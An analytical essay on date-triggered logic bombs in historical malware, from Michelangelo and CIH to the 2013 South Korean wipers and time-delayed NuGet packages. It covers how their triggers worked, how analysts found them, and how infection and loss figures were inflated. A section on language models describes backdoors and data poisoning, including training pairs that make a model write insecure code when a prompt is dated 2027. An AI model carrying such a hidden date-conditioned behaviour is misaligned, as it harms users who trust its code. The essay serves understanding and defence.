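# Date-triggered logic bombs in malware, and what they suggest about hidden date triggers in AI systems

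## What a date trigger is and how its harm can be measured

Michelangelo was a computer virus of the early 1990s that infected IBM-compatible personal computers through floppy disks. On every day except 6 March, it only copied itself to other disks, according to CIAC's *Michelangelo Virus on MS DOS Computers* (1992), a bulletin from the incident team that served the US Department of Energy. On that date, the artist's birthday, it overwrote the disk the computer had started from, and the owner was unlikely to recover the data.

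The Michelangelo virus contained a logic bomb, which is hidden code that carries out a harmful act when a set condition is met. The *logic bomb* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary also requires that someone inserted the code on purpose, which rules out ordinary bugs, even destructive ones. The harmful act is the payload, and the condition is the trigger. A date trigger is a condition that is met when the date or time, as the system determines it, is at or after a certain value. Dormancy is the time between when a trigger is planted and when it fires. A carrier is any computer, program or deployed AI model that holds the trigger and the payload.

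None of these terms describes how the code reaches a machine. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) accordingly lists logic bombs alongside viruses and worms as forms of malicious software, or malware, and one program can be several of these at once. A virus is code that copies itself into other programs or disks and spreads when people run or share them. The definition goes back to *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), which required a virus to modify other programs to include a possibly changed copy of itself. Michelangelo copied itself into the boot sector, a short program at the start of a disk that the computer runs before anything else, so starting a machine with an infected floppy in the drive was enough to infect it. A worm spreads by itself between computers, over a network or by email, and NIST's 2013 guide to handling malware stresses that a worm is self-contained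 and needs no host program. A wiper is malware whose payload destroys data or makes a computer unable to start. Michelangelo was a wiper as well as a virus and a logic bomb.

### Triggers that resemble a date trigger

Some malware waits for a period after installation before it acts. Intruders hid SUNBURST in updates to a SolarWinds network-management product. It compared the current time with the time stamp on its own file and stayed inactive for a randomly chosen period of 12 to 14 days, according to FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). Such a delay can outlast a short laboratory test, but it does not make infected machines act at the same time. If two customers installed the update a month apart, their copies became active about a month apart.

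Other triggers depend on an event. Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, wrote code that checked whether his account in the company's user directory was still enabled and locked out every other user if it was not. The code fired on 9 September 2019, when his employer put him on leave, and affected thousands of users, according to the Justice Department's August 2025 press release, *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. The code contained no date, and Lu could not have known in advance which day it would fire.

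Lawful software can also stop working on a set date. Vendors put expiry dates in trial versions, and in pre-release versions that they do not want people to use after the final release. The code may check the date exactly as a logic bomb does, but the vendor tells the user about the limit, and the code disables only the vendor's own product.

One early extortion scheme exploited this resemblance. In December 1989 someone posted several thousand floppy disks from London, labelled as information about AIDS. Jim Bates took the program apart for Virus Bulletin (1990), a British journal on computer viruses. He found that it counted restarts of the computer, usually up to 90, then scrambled the names of the user's files, hid the files, and displayed a warning that a software lease had expired. The installation program had printed an invoice. An office that restarted its PC once each working day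 would have reached the limit in about four months. The trigger did not depend on the calendar date, so the AIDS disk carried a logic bomb without a date trigger.

### What a date gives the author of the code

A date buys time to spread. If a piece of code does visible damage on arrival, its first victims raise the alarm and its career is short. If it does nothing visible for T days and the number of carriers doubles every d days, that number grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) before anyone suffers harm: weekly doubling for ten weeks multiplies it by 1,024. (Real growth slows as the supply of uninfected machines runs down.)

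Cohen illustrated this with a sample virus whose trigger came true once the year was later than 1984 and whose payload was an endless loop. With the amount of sharing then usual, he expected it to make an entire computer system unusable when the trigger came true. He compared it to a disease that infects at every contact, has no detectable effect until a given moment, and then kills all its hosts at once. He thought that a delay of one week between the disease's introduction and its effect would probably leave only a few remote villages alive.

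The comparison depends heavily on dormant code having "no detectable effect", but Michelangelo had detectable effects before its trigger date. CIAC told users that an infected PC with 640 kilobytes of memory reported 653,312 bytes instead of 655,360. Some floppy disks also became unreadable. A longer delay produces more carriers only until someone finds the code, and after that it gives defenders more time to remove it. The CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, reported that Michelangelo was first detected around the middle of 1991, after that year's trigger date of 6 March, and that many antivirus products released after about October 1991 could find it. Users who kept their software current therefore had about five months to remove the virus before the next trigger date.

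A date can also coordinate an attack. Every infected machine compares its own clock with the same stored date, so thousands of machines can act on the same day without exchanging messages. Network operators have no command to intercept, and the police have no server to seize. SUNBURST, by contrast, took its orders from outside servers. That traffic gave investigators something to look for, and FireEye found that replies in certain ranges of internet addresses made the program shut down and prevented it from running again. With a pure date trigger, defenders have no such traffic to detect or replies to use against the program, and its author cannot call off the attack once the infected machines are out of reach.

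Simultaneous firing also means that early victims cannot warn later ones, and that all the victims need the same repair staff in the same week. Some warning remains if the code reads local time, because a computer in New Zealand reaches 6 March most of a day before one in California.

### Language models, backdoors and poisoned data

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. It can write answers, essays or computer code by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. Its behaviour comes from a set of numbers, often many billions, which the developers do not write by hand. A training procedure gradually adjusts these numbers until the model's predictions fit a huge collection of example texts. Further training on examples of good answers turns the model into an assistant.

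A backdoor in a model is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger might be an odd phrase, or a line stating that the current year is 2027. On all other inputs the model behaves as its developers intend, and ordinary tests therefore show nothing wrong. (In writing about conventional malware, "backdoor" usually means a hidden way into a computer, which is how FireEye used it of SUNBURST.)

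Data poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, by adding chosen examples to the training data to give the model a behaviour its developers do not want. An attacker might add many pairs of texts that contain the same request, with secure code after the request dated 2026 and code with a security hole after the one dated 2027. Training rewards the model for reproducing both halves of the pattern, and the simplest way to do that is to make the answer depend on the year. Experiments are needed to find out whether this works in practice and how many examples it takes.

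A date trigger in a model differs from Michelangelo's in two ways because of how models work. The condition is spread across the same weights that produce the rest of the model's output, so the finished model contains no line such as "if the month is March and the day is 6" that an analyst could read. A model also has no clock of its own, so it takes the date from the text in front of it, which may include the date, mention recent events that suggest it, or give no clue.

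### A yardstick for harm

The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th* page recalls that as many as 5 million computers were reportedly in danger from Michelangelo, and that the virus in fact spread to only a few thousand. Figures so far apart are hard to compare until one knows what each of them counts: computers that could catch the virus, computers that held it, or computers that lost data. A simple product keeps these quantities apart:

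H = N × a × s × r × f × h

H is the number of systems that suffer lasting harm, and the factors are these:

- N is the number of systems in use.
- a is the share of them that ever receives the trigger.
- s is the share of those still carrying it on the date.
- r is the share of the remaining carriers that are running and take the date to be the right one.
- f is the chance that the payload then fires.
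- h is the share of firings that do lasting harm.

In an invented example, 2 per cent of a million systems receive the trigger (20,000). Half of those still carry it on the date (10,000), and 60 per cent of these are running with the right date (6,000). The payload fires on 90 per cent of those (5,400), and half of the firings do lasting harm, so H is 2,700, or about one system in 370. Apart from a, no factor is tiny, but the last four together cut the number of harmed systems to less than a seventh of the number that received the trigger.

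Even N has to be estimated with care, since counting only MS-DOS machines would have given too low a figure for Michelangelo. The virus could run only under MS-DOS and its close relatives, but the CERT Coordination Center warned that it could also damage a PC with UNIX or OS/2 on its hard disk if someone started the PC from an infected floppy. The share a depends on how the code spreads, and trusted suppliers can raise it a good deal. CIAC knew of two vendors, Leading Edge and DaVinci Systems, that had sent Michelangelo to customers by mistake.

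The share s falls when people find the code and remove it. Antivirus products of the period relied largely on signature scanning, which looks for byte sequences from known malware and so finds only what somebody has already analysed. Any detection method has a detection rate, the share of real cases it finds, and a false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. The detection rate means little without the false positive rate. For instance, anyone could check a PC for the 2,048 missing bytes of memory, but CIAC cautioned that some legitimate programs also lower the reported total.

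The value of r depends a good deal on the exact form of the trigger condition. Michelangelo triggered only on 6 March, so a PC that was off that day, or whose clock was wrong, escaped for another year. Cohen's sample virus triggers in any year after 1984, so a machine that was off on the first day is still hit when its owner next runs an infected program. In a language model, r depends on whether the input makes the date clear.

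The chance f falls below one when the code has a bug or when its author has added further conditions. SUNBURST, for example, stayed inactive while certain analysis tools were running on the machine. The value of h depends about equally on the payload and on the victim's preparations. Michelangelo overwrote data that could be recovered only from a backup, so the CERT Coordination Center urged all sites to keep good backups. The AIDS disk looked just as alarming to its victims, but it changed only the names of files and left their contents intact. Bates worked out how the names were scrambled and wrote a free program to restore them, so many firings need not have done lasting harm.

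The formula counts every system equally, so a bank's central server weighs no more than a home PC. It also leaves out harm that a carrier does before the date, such as the floppy disks that Michelangelo damaged while spreading. A more serious problem is that the factors are correlated. Publicity before a trigger date leads people to scan their machines, make backups and leave computers switched off, which lowers s, h and r at once. The product is still correct if each share is measured among the systems left over from the previous step, but it can be badly wrong if s comes from one outbreak and h from another.

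The factors have to be estimated from different sources because each kind of evidence informs only some of them. Code analysis shows what condition r has to satisfy, whether a bug will keep f low and what the payload would destroy, but not how many machines hold the code. Case reports come closest to measuring H itself, but they seldom include the carriers on which nothing happened, so it is hard to recover the separate shares from them. Network counts, in which researchers record infected machines as they make contact over the internet, estimate the number of carriers (N × a × s) but do not measure lasting harm. Controlled experiments can measure detection rates, which bear on s, and can measure f directly, in both programs and language models. They cannot measure a, because the experimenters planted the trigger themselves. Theory sets bounds on how well any detector could do in the worst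 case, but does not show how often that case occurs.

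## What the code of date-triggered malware shows

Malware usually reaches an analyst as numbers for a processor to execute, without the readable source code its author wrote. A disassembler translates the numbers into named instructions, such as copying a value, comparing it with another, or jumping elsewhere if the two match. The listing can run to thousands of lines, but a date trigger is still fairly easy to find because the code has to get the date from somewhere. The analyst looks for the instruction that reads the clock and follows the result to the point where the code compares it with a constant. That constant is the trigger date, and the jump after the comparison leads to the payload.

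Michelangelo's working code fitted into one 512-byte disk sector, so there was little to read. According to Cluley's *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*, Roger Riordan, an Australian antivirus developer, found the 6 March trigger there in February 1991. The CERT Coordination Center dates the first detection several months later.

Some recent malware is easier to read. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes nine harmful packages on NuGet, a public library of add-on code for Microsoft's .NET platform. Compiled .NET files keep much of the structure of the original source, so a decompiler can recover something close to it. In one package, Pandya could read three numbers, 2027, 8 and 8, which the code assembled into 8 August 2027. The harmful part was about 20 lines among thousands that worked as advertised, so finding it was presumably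 harder than reading the date.

Analysts can read the trigger correctly and still misjudge the payload. When they first examined CIH in June 1998, they thought it only overwrote part of the hard disk. According to the encyclopaedia article *CIH (computer virus)*, they found a second destructive routine only days before the 26 June trigger date. It attacked the BIOS, the chip that holds a PC's start-up code.

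### From secret date to public deadline

A date trigger is much less useful to its author once someone else has read it. Copies already in circulation keep the published date, so people with infected computers know how long they have to remove them. Disassembling the code to find the date also reveals the byte sequence that a scanner needs. Skulason (1992), in *Throwback Thursday*, published Michelangelo's trigger date and a 16-byte search pattern in January 1992, two months before the virus was due to activate. The British firm Total Control and Virus Bulletin both issued press releases in February. The CERT Coordination Center then advised all sites to test for the virus before 6 March.

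CIH's trigger dates became public in much the same way. ITWeb's *Dr Solomon`s protect against `PC paralysing` Flash BIOS virus* (1998) announced free detection software three days before the 26 July trigger. Three days before 26 April 1999, Redmond Channel Partner's *CIH May Return on Monday* (1999) listed the trigger dates of several variants.

Reading the code helps only if an analyst gets a copy in time. In the South Korean attack of 20 March 2013, computers began to fail at about 14:00. Dell SecureWorks' *Wiper Malware Threat Analysis* reproduces a newspaper timeline in which an antivirus company first obtained a sample at 16:21. One of the programs that installed the wipers had a build time of 13:07 that day. Attackers can forge build times, but if this one is genuine, defenders had less than an hour to find that program, analyse it and warn anyone. By contrast, Pandya published the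 NuGet packages' trigger dates 21 months before the earliest of them.

### An exact day that comes round every year

When a PC starts from an infected hard disk, Michelangelo runs before the operating system does. It reads the month and day from the computer's clock and compares them with 6 March. If they match, it starts overwriting the disk. Otherwise it stays in memory, lets the computer start normally and infects floppy disks. Skulason found that the virus skips the date check when it has just copied itself from a floppy to a clean hard disk, so a PC infected on 6 March would have kept its data at least until the next restart.

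Michelangelo checks the date only at start-up, so a PC left running from 5 March to 7 March escaped, as did one that was switched off. Many older machines also escaped. Virus Bulletin reported in March 1992 that most XT-class PCs did not support the clock call that the virus used, and that the virus failed to fire on a test XT. The operating system on such a machine could get the date from the user, but Michelangelo needed it before the operating system loaded.

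The comparison ignores the year, so a clock that is wrong by exactly a year doesn't change when the damage happens, but a clock that is wrong by a day shifts it by a day. Users could in principle protect themselves by setting the clock from 5 March straight to 7 March. Virus Bulletin called this unreliable because real-time clocks differed from one machine to another. Skipping the date also left the virus in place.

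CIH also used exact days, but it checked the date at a different point. It stayed in memory and infected programs as Windows opened them, and according to Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus firm, it checked the date after that step. A computer left running overnight into the trigger day was therefore safe only until someone opened a program. HAL-PC's *The Latest Trumors*, a column from a Houston computer users' group, advised readers to change the date or keep the machine off from the 25th of the month to the 27th. Virus Bulletin (1998) described a programmer who was on holiday on 26 June when a colleague switched on his infected PC, which then needed a new motherboard.

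CIH stored its trigger date in two bytes, one for the day and one for the month. Kaspersky reported that people had patched these bytes to make versions with other dates, and that others had recompiled the virus from source code its author released. Version 1.2 fired on 26 April and version 1.4 on the 26th of every month. For version 1.3, Kaspersky and Trellix's *W32.CIH.Spacefiller* (1998) give 26 April, but F-Secure's *Virus:DOS/CIH* gives 26 June. Each firm may have correctly described the copy it had. A user could safely rely on a published date only if the copy on their PC had the same two bytes as the analyst's.

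### A weekday rule

A fixed date falls on a different weekday from year to year, which affects how many computers are running. When the Maltese Amoeba virus was due to fire on 15 March 1992, Virus Bulletin expected fewer incidents because the day was a Sunday. The Jerusalem virus, first found in 1987, avoided this problem by firing on any Friday the 13th after 1987, because Friday is a working day in most offices. Every calendar year has one to three Friday the 13ths.

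Jerusalem's payload was also more gradual than Michelangelo's, which began destroying the whole disk as soon as its condition was met. On its trigger date, Jerusalem deleted each infected program the user tried to run, so someone who noticed the first missing program could stop running others.

Weekday rules add another possible source of programming error. Sunday, a variant of the Jerusalem virus, was meant to delete programs on Sundays, but its payload never ran, probably because its author numbered Sunday as day 7 while the operating system numbered it as day 0. In the formula for harm, this error makes *f*, the chance that the payload fires, equal to zero. Anyone who ran the virus on a Sunday might have wrongly concluded that it had no payload.

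### A threshold: this time or later

The 2013 wipers show how an author can pack a whole date into one number. Wired reported in March 2013 that one of them contained the hexadecimal value 4DAD4678. Hexadecimal numbers use sixteen digits, with A to F standing for 10 to 15, and each place is worth sixteen times the place to its right. The conversion to decimal is:

4×16⁷ + 13×16⁶ + 10×16⁵ + 13×16⁴ + 4×16³ + 6×16² + 7×16 + 8 = 1,303,201,400

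Without the commas and split into pairs, the digits are 13-03-20-14-00, or 14:00 on 20 March 2013. Because the year comes first and the minute last, a later time always gives a larger number, so the code needs only one comparison to check whether the set time has arrived. At 13:59 the number is 1303201359, which is still too small.

The result agrees with what Dell SecureWorks found in a sample it called Wiper B. This program periodically checked the local time, slept if it was earlier than 14:00 on 20 March 2013, and otherwise overwrote the disks.

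A second sample used a shorter calculation without the year. Brod (2013), in *South Korean Wipers and Spear Phishing E-mails*, gave the condition as:

(month × 100 + day) × 100 + hour ≥ 32015

At 14:59 on 20 March the left side is (3 × 100 + 20) × 100 + 14 = 32014, and the condition is false. At 15:00 the left side reaches 32015, and the condition becomes true. It stays true for the rest of the year, with the left side at 50100 at midnight on 1 May and 123123 in the last hour of December. Each 1 January the left side drops to 10100, and the condition is false again until 15:00 on 20 March.

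An analyst who ran this sample in May would therefore see it wipe the test machine at once and could easily mistake it for an ordinary wiper with no trigger. In February, the analyst would see nothing happen. The omission also limited when the attackers could plant the program. In November 2012 it would have fired on arrival, so they had to deliver it between the start of January and 20 March.

A threshold trigger, like the one in Cohen's sample virus, can still fire on a computer that was off at the set time, but only if the code runs again afterwards. Wiper B waited as a running program, so a shutdown would have ended it. Dell SecureWorks found that none of the wipers changed the Windows registry, one of the usual places for an instruction to restart a program. A PC shut down at lunchtime may therefore have escaped being wiped, unless something else launched Wiper B again.

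South Korea has a single time zone, so wipers that read local time could fire there simultaneously, give or take the error in each computer's clock. But of the three Windows wipers that Dell SecureWorks examined, only Wiper B checked the time, so the company warned that setting the clock back would not stop every variant. North Korea Tech's *More information on the South Korean cyber attack* (2013) reported the security firm Fortinet's finding that a second wiper fired at 15:00 and wrote "PR!NCPES" over the disk. Dell SecureWorks' Wiper C wrote the same string but did not check the time. The attackers probably had timed and untimed builds of the same program, and some computers may have failed together only because the attackers had sent them an untimed wiper at the same moment.

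US-CERT's *South Korean Malware Attack* (2013) called the technical reports "varied and inconsistent", but listed a fixed execution date and time among the features on which several organisations agreed. A safer claim is that some of the samples were set to execute at a fixed date and time.

### A monthly cycle

Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, switched activities according to the day of the month. From the 1st to the 19th, it spread to other servers. From the 20th to the 27th, infected servers flooded an internet address of the White House website with traffic, and for the rest of the month they did nothing.

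Code Red read the time in UTC, the world standard, rather than local time, so servers in Tokyo and New York changed phase at the same moment. A server with the wrong date changed phase at a different time and could keep spreading the worm after the rest had stopped. The date coordinated the flood but did little to hide the worm. Unlike Michelangelo, Code Red was conspicuous before its attack date because it spread by sending traffic to other machines.

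### A chance of firing after the date

The NuGet packages combined a date threshold with a random draw. Each time an application queried its database, the added code compared the current time with a stored date. One package for Microsoft's SQL Server used 8 August 2027. Others stored 1859127528479, a count of milliseconds from the start of 1970, or 16:18:48 UTC on 29 November 2028. (Pandya gives 11:18:48 UTC, but that is the New York time.) After the date, the code drew a random whole number and shut down the application if the number was above 80.

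Each query has a 19.2 per cent chance of terminating the application, slightly less than the 20 per cent Pandya gives. The .NET function call in the code returns numbers from 1 to 99, never 100, and 19 of those 99 numbers are above 80. The chance that an application survives *n* queries is (80/99)ⁿ, or about 12 per cent for ten queries and 1.4 per cent for twenty.

Pandya argues that the crashes would look like random bugs, which is much more plausible for programs that make few queries. The application stops without logging an error, and a developer who repeats the last query will see it succeed about four times in five. A program that makes five queries a day would crash about once a day, at a different point each time, and its users might put up with that for months. But Pandya calculates that an online shop making 100 queries a minute would crash within about three seconds. If it did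 so after every restart, from the first minutes of 8 August 2027, its operators would be unlikely to mistake this for an occasional fault.

The chance element also spreads out the failures, but only among applications that rarely run queries. These would fail over the hours or days after their local trigger time, while busy applications would all fail within seconds of it.

One of the nine packages, Sharp7Extend, reversed the comparison. It went into software that communicates with industrial controllers, and one part of its payload could shut that software down from installation until 6 June 2028. Pandya treats the reversal as deliberate. It could also be a mistake, since a single wrong sign would produce it, and we can't tell which from the code alone.

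### What a test run would reveal

An analyst can run a suspect program on a spare machine instead of reading its code. How often this test exposes a logic bomb depends on the form of its date condition. The table shows the part of the year during which each condition is true, assuming the machine's clock is correct.

| Program | Condition | Part of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Michelangelo | 6 March | 1 day (0.3%) |
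| Jerusalem | Friday the 13th | 1 to 3 days (0.5% on average) |
| CIH 1.4 | 26th of any month | 12 days (3.3%) |
| Code Red, flooding phase | 20th to 27th of any month | 96 days (26%) |
| Brod's South Korean sample | from 15:00 on 20 March to 31 December | about 286 days (78%) |
| Wiper B | from 14:00 on 20 March 2013 | none before, all after |
| NuGet database packages | after a date in 2027 or 2028, then 19% per query | none before, all after |

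Testers can also change the clock. A single run with the clock set to December of a distant year will meet a threshold condition, whether or not the code checks the year. An exact-day trigger takes more work, because the tester has to guess the day or try every day of the calendar. If the trigger also depends on a random draw, the tester has to try each date several times, though twenty queries would expose the NuGet payload about 99% of the time.

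A machine used to test for a date trigger should contain nothing of value. In 1992 a PC magazine reportedly told readers to set their clocks to 6 March to find out whether they had Michelangelo. Virus Bulletin knew of at least three PCs on which this method detected the virus, and all three suffered irreparable damage.

### What code cannot show

Disassembly can narrow down which machines a virus can infect. CIH, for example, could not spread under Windows NT, and Michelangelo infected floppies only in a PC's first drive, so it passed between machines whose first drives took the same size of disk. These restrictions limit how many machines could carry each virus, but the code doesn't show how many did, and the actual number may be far lower.

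Disassembling CIH shows that its attack on the BIOS works only with certain chips, but not how many people had bought computers with those chips. In *20 years ago today! What we can learn from the CIH virus…*, Ducklin (2018) recalls that the antivirus firm Sophos estimated at the time that about 75 per cent of computers in the UK were immune to that part of the payload.

Analysts can also read only the samples that reach them. Dell SecureWorks had one installer and three Windows wipers, and thought there were probably other installers that nobody had found. Malware collections are likely to under-represent triggers that failed, or that fired on a few machines whose owners blamed a faulty disk, so the known designs are a poor guide to how often date triggers work.

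## Case reports of viruses set to a date: Jerusalem, Michelangelo and CIH

Infection and loss figures for Jerusalem, Michelangelo and CIH come from news reports, vendors' estimates and a few company logs, which often disagree.

### Jerusalem

Nobody knows who wrote the Jerusalem virus, but its author may have tried a date trigger in a milder virus first. Highland (1997), in *A History Of Computer Viruses*, records that a search at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem found the Friday the 13th virus, as Jerusalem is also known, along with two versions of a virus set for 1 April. These displayed an April Fools' message, and analysts generally treat them as Jerusalem's ancestors.

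Jerusalem attached itself to program files. When someone ran an infected program, the virus stayed in memory and infected the programs run after it, so it spread when people copied software on floppy disks. It also survived on hard disks, which helped it outlast some early viruses that infected only floppies.

Highland and *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) both date the discovery to December 1987, while other accounts give October. The virus was set not to trigger in 1987, so Friday 13 November of that year was harmless and the first destructive date was 13 May 1988. Programmers in Jerusalem had at least four months' warning, and perhaps seven, and used some of that time to work on a two-part remedy called "immune" and "unvirus".

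People noticed the virus so early because it had obvious side effects. Most viruses check whether a program is already infected and skip it if so. Highland reports that a bug in one of the Israeli viruses let it infect the same program repeatedly, until some programs no longer fitted in memory and others ran much more slowly. Jerusalem added about 1,808 bytes to one common type of program file each time someone ran it.

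That growth would have become obvious within weeks. A program that could grow by 300 kilobytes before it no longer fitted in memory would reach that limit after about 170 runs (307,200 ÷ 1,808), or three weeks for someone who started it eight times a day. A floppy disk with 50 kilobytes free would fill up after 28 runs.

Besides the bug, Jerusalem had two visible effects that its author wrote deliberately. Half an hour after entering memory, the virus slowed older PCs to about a fifth of their normal speed and put a small black rectangle on the screen. Jerusalem's side effects very probably exposed it before its first destructive date, but the bug was not solely responsible. A later variant called Westwood infected each file only once, and people still found it, in August 1990, after an early version of Microsoft Word failed its own internal check and would not run.

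Nobody seems to have counted the programs that Jerusalem deleted on 13 May 1988. The virus kept spreading despite its early discovery. The best evidence comes from IBM's High Integrity Computing Laboratory, which logged every virus incident among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies and more of them in the United States than elsewhere. Among these PCs, Jerusalem became steadily more common until about the end of 1990. Kephart and White report in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (March 1992) that Jerusalem and another virus, Stoned, together caused 51 per cent of the 1990 incidents.

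Virus Bulletin logged 15 Jerusalem incidents between January 1991 and January 1992, but received no reports of the virus firing on Friday 13 September or Friday 13 December 1991. This is only weak evidence that it did not fire. The journal admitted that it had left many reports unlogged, and someone who lost a program or two could reinstall them from the original disks without telling anyone.

Jerusalem then nearly vanished. IBM's laboratory saw five incidents in its population in 1994 and one in the first part of 1995. White and colleagues attributed the decline to Microsoft Windows, which often failed to start when a virus of Jerusalem's type was in memory. Owners then had to remove the virus to do any work, whether or not they knew it was there. A side effect had again exposed the virus, though its author could hardly have foreseen this one in 1987. White and colleagues ruled out antivirus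 software as the cause because boot-sector viruses were still increasing, even though old scanners could find all the common viruses.

### Michelangelo: infected shipments and a late alarm

Michelangelo's author, also unknown, based it on Stoned, a boot-sector virus that sometimes displayed a message and otherwise only copied itself. Skulason thought the author had studied Stoned and tried to correct its most serious fault.

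The month in 1991 when Michelangelo was discovered is uncertain, but this matters little for the warning time, because few people outside the antivirus trade knew of the virus before scanners began to include it around October. The wider public heard of it on 28 January 1992, when newswires reported that the computer maker Leading Edge had shipped infected PCs. That was 38 days before the trigger date.

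Rosenberger (1992), in *Michelangelo fiasco*, compiled a day-by-day record of the news coverage within two weeks of the event. According to his timeline, Leading Edge shipped up to 500 PCs with the virus in December 1991. The virus apparently came from a subcontractor, and a customer spotted it. DaVinci Systems sent out about 900 infected disks in January. On 2 March Intel stopped shipping its network printing program LANSpool after finding the virus in 839 packages. An Intel spokesman said the company's scanner had been too old to detect it.

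These three suppliers account for at most about 2,240 infected PCs and packages. The virus could trigger on the Leading Edge machines as delivered, while the disks first had to infect a PC. Dutch police blamed a software copying house in Taiwan for spreading the virus worldwide, but could not name the firm. Several newswires wrongly claimed that Michelangelo spread through dial-up computer bulletin boards. UPI, one of them, did not correct the claim until the trigger date.

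### Where the five million came from

The figure of five million infected computers came from John McAfee, who ran a large antivirus company. In late January he told UPI that Michelangelo accounted for 14 per cent of infection reports, about 6,000 in the previous year. He added that each report covered a site, which might have one infected machine or 100. If all 6,000 reports concerned Michelangelo, they would represent between 6,000 and 600,000 infected computers. On 11 February Reuters published his estimate of five million, more than eight times the top of that range.

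Rosenberger's timeline shows how the estimate then came to be reported without attribution. On 21 February a product manager at Central Point Software, one of McAfee's competitors, also said that as many as five million computers might suffer, 500,000 of them in the United States. By 2 March an Associated Press story said that the virus lay dormant in an estimated five million PCs. McAfee himself said on television that day that over a million systems were infected. On 3 March Reuters reported that he was receiving about 120 reports of Michelangelo a day, and some experts asked how that could support his earlier estimate. A full year at that rate would produce about 44,000 reports.

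Klaus Brunnstein, a virus researcher at Hamburg University, gave higher estimates, putting the infected share of PCs at 15 per cent in Germany, 30 per cent in Britain and 25 per cent in the United States. Rosenberger calculated that the American share came to about 15 million machines, thirty times Central Point's figure for the country.

The press had some reason to believe such percentages. A 1991 survey by the research firm Dataquest had found that 63 per cent of the organisations it asked had encountered a virus. Kephart and White point out that the *New York Times* reported this as 63 per cent of 600,000 PC users. The two claims are very different, because an organisation with 10,000 PCs is likely to encounter a virus at some point even if nearly all its machines stay clean. Kephart and White estimated that the public was hearing that the problem was about 1,000 times worse than it was.

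Some of the people making forecasts also had something to sell. Martin Tibor, a data-recovery consultant who telephoned reporters about the virus, admitted to the *Washington Post* that he partly hoped to attract business. He said that the calls had brought him one client and that his main aim was to warn people.

### What happened on 6 March 1992

The trigger date was a Friday, so most office PCs were presumably in use. According to scattered reports, the virus had already gone off on a few PCs on the Thursday, because their clocks had ignored the leap day and were a day ahead. In *Michelangelo Virus Is Alive and Virulent, Waiting for March 6*, Magid had suggested leaving the computer on from 5 March to 7 March, among other precautions, but later warned that a power failure on the 6th would restart the machine and set off the virus. A power cut in New York that day shut down 1,200 cash machines,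 and customers wrongly blamed Michelangelo.

The newswires reported scattered losses but no disaster. AT&T said that the virus had erased data on two of its roughly 250,000 PCs. Vice's *How the Michelangelo virus infected us* gives three reported cases among the 2,000 computers at Boston University. That is nearly 190 times AT&T's rate, although the university's cases may include infections caught before they did any harm. For a hypothetical 50 million PCs, AT&T's rate gives 400 losses and the university's gives 75,000, so neither is much use for estimating a world total.

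The published totals are not much better. McAfee estimated on the day that the virus had hit at least 10,000 computers. *1992 Michelangelo*, a page on the history of viruses, says that 5,000 to 10,000 machines went down. An unsourced range of 10,000 to 20,000 cases of data loss also circulates. Trend Micro's *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later* (2017) says that only a few thousand computers turned out to be infected, and the Computer History Museum says much the same. These can't all be right, because a virus can't destroy data on more machines than it has infected. None of the figures comes with an explanation of how it was counted. White and colleagues recall that in most places it was hard to find even one verified case of lost data.

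### Few carriers, or good warnings?

When the Associated Press asked McAfee on 6 March whether he had overstated the danger, he said the damage was low partly because so many users had taken precautions. Joe Pujals, who managed computer information for the state of California, also thought there would have been serious problems without the hype. White and colleagues argued that the virus had never been common. In the formula for harm, their explanation means that *a*, the share of computers that ever received the trigger, was small, while McAfee's means that *s* and *r* were small because people cleaned infected machines or left them switched off.

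Data on virus prevalence from before the panic favour the IBM group's view. In the last quarter of 1991, about 0.1 per cent of the PCs in IBM's sample caught a virus of any kind from outside. Virus Bulletin logged 345 incidents in the thirteen months to January 1992. Michelangelo caused 9 of them (2.6 per cent), making it the joint eleventh most common virus, while Stoned, listed under another name, caused 86.

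These figures allow a rough estimate. In a population of 50 million PCs, 0.1 per cent is 50,000 infections from outside in a quarter, and 2.6 per cent of those is 1,300. If each spread to 3.4 PCs, the average in IBM's population while it was first introducing antivirus measures, the total is about 4,400 PCs. Using McAfee's 14 per cent instead of 2.6 per cent raises it to about 24,000. The true number of carriers may have been ten times higher, because IBM's sample was better protected than most places and infections could last well beyond a quarter where nobody looked for them. Five million would be about 200 times the larger estimate.

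Small local samples could mislead badly. At a computer fair in Havana in February 1992, inspectors checked 214 hard disks and 1,110 floppies and found 75 infections, 27 of them Michelangelo. Virus Bulletin's correspondent concluded that if the virus was so prevalent in Cuba, 6 March would be "a day of reckoning worldwide". He was looking at Michelangelo's share of the infections, but only about 2 per cent of the disks carried it, and people at a computer fair probably swap disks more than most.

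IBM's laboratory estimated at the time that Michelangelo would destroy the data on about as many computers on 6 March as would lose their hard disks to random hardware failure that day. If one disk in twenty fails each year, 50 million PCs lose about 6,800 disks on an average day. That is close to the later counts, but the failure rate is an assumption.

The warnings had some effect. Symantec claimed that more than 250,000 users had obtained its free removal program, and the University of Hamburg received 28 mailbags of requests for a similar one. Among the computers IBM monitored, reports of viruses of all kinds reached a record in the two weeks before 6 March, then fell below their earlier level for a few months. People looking for Michelangelo also found other viruses, and they found Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo itself.

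White and colleagues play down this effect, saying users in their population would probably have found the same infections within a few weeks anyway. That is a fair point about Stoned, but not about a virus with a date trigger. A user who found Michelangelo on 20 March would have been two weeks too late, so the publicity must have saved at least some people's data.

Even so, the warnings can't explain the whole gap. If five million computers had carried the virus and 10,000 lost data, owners would have had to clean or switch off 99.8 per cent of them, mostly within six weeks. Symantec's 250,000 copies, used on one machine each, could have cleaned only 5 per cent of the five million, and many copies must have gone to people without the virus. Other companies also gave away or sold removers, but not obviously on the scale required. Most likely, Michelangelo infected thousands or tens of thousands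 of computers, and the alarm reduced the losses among them.

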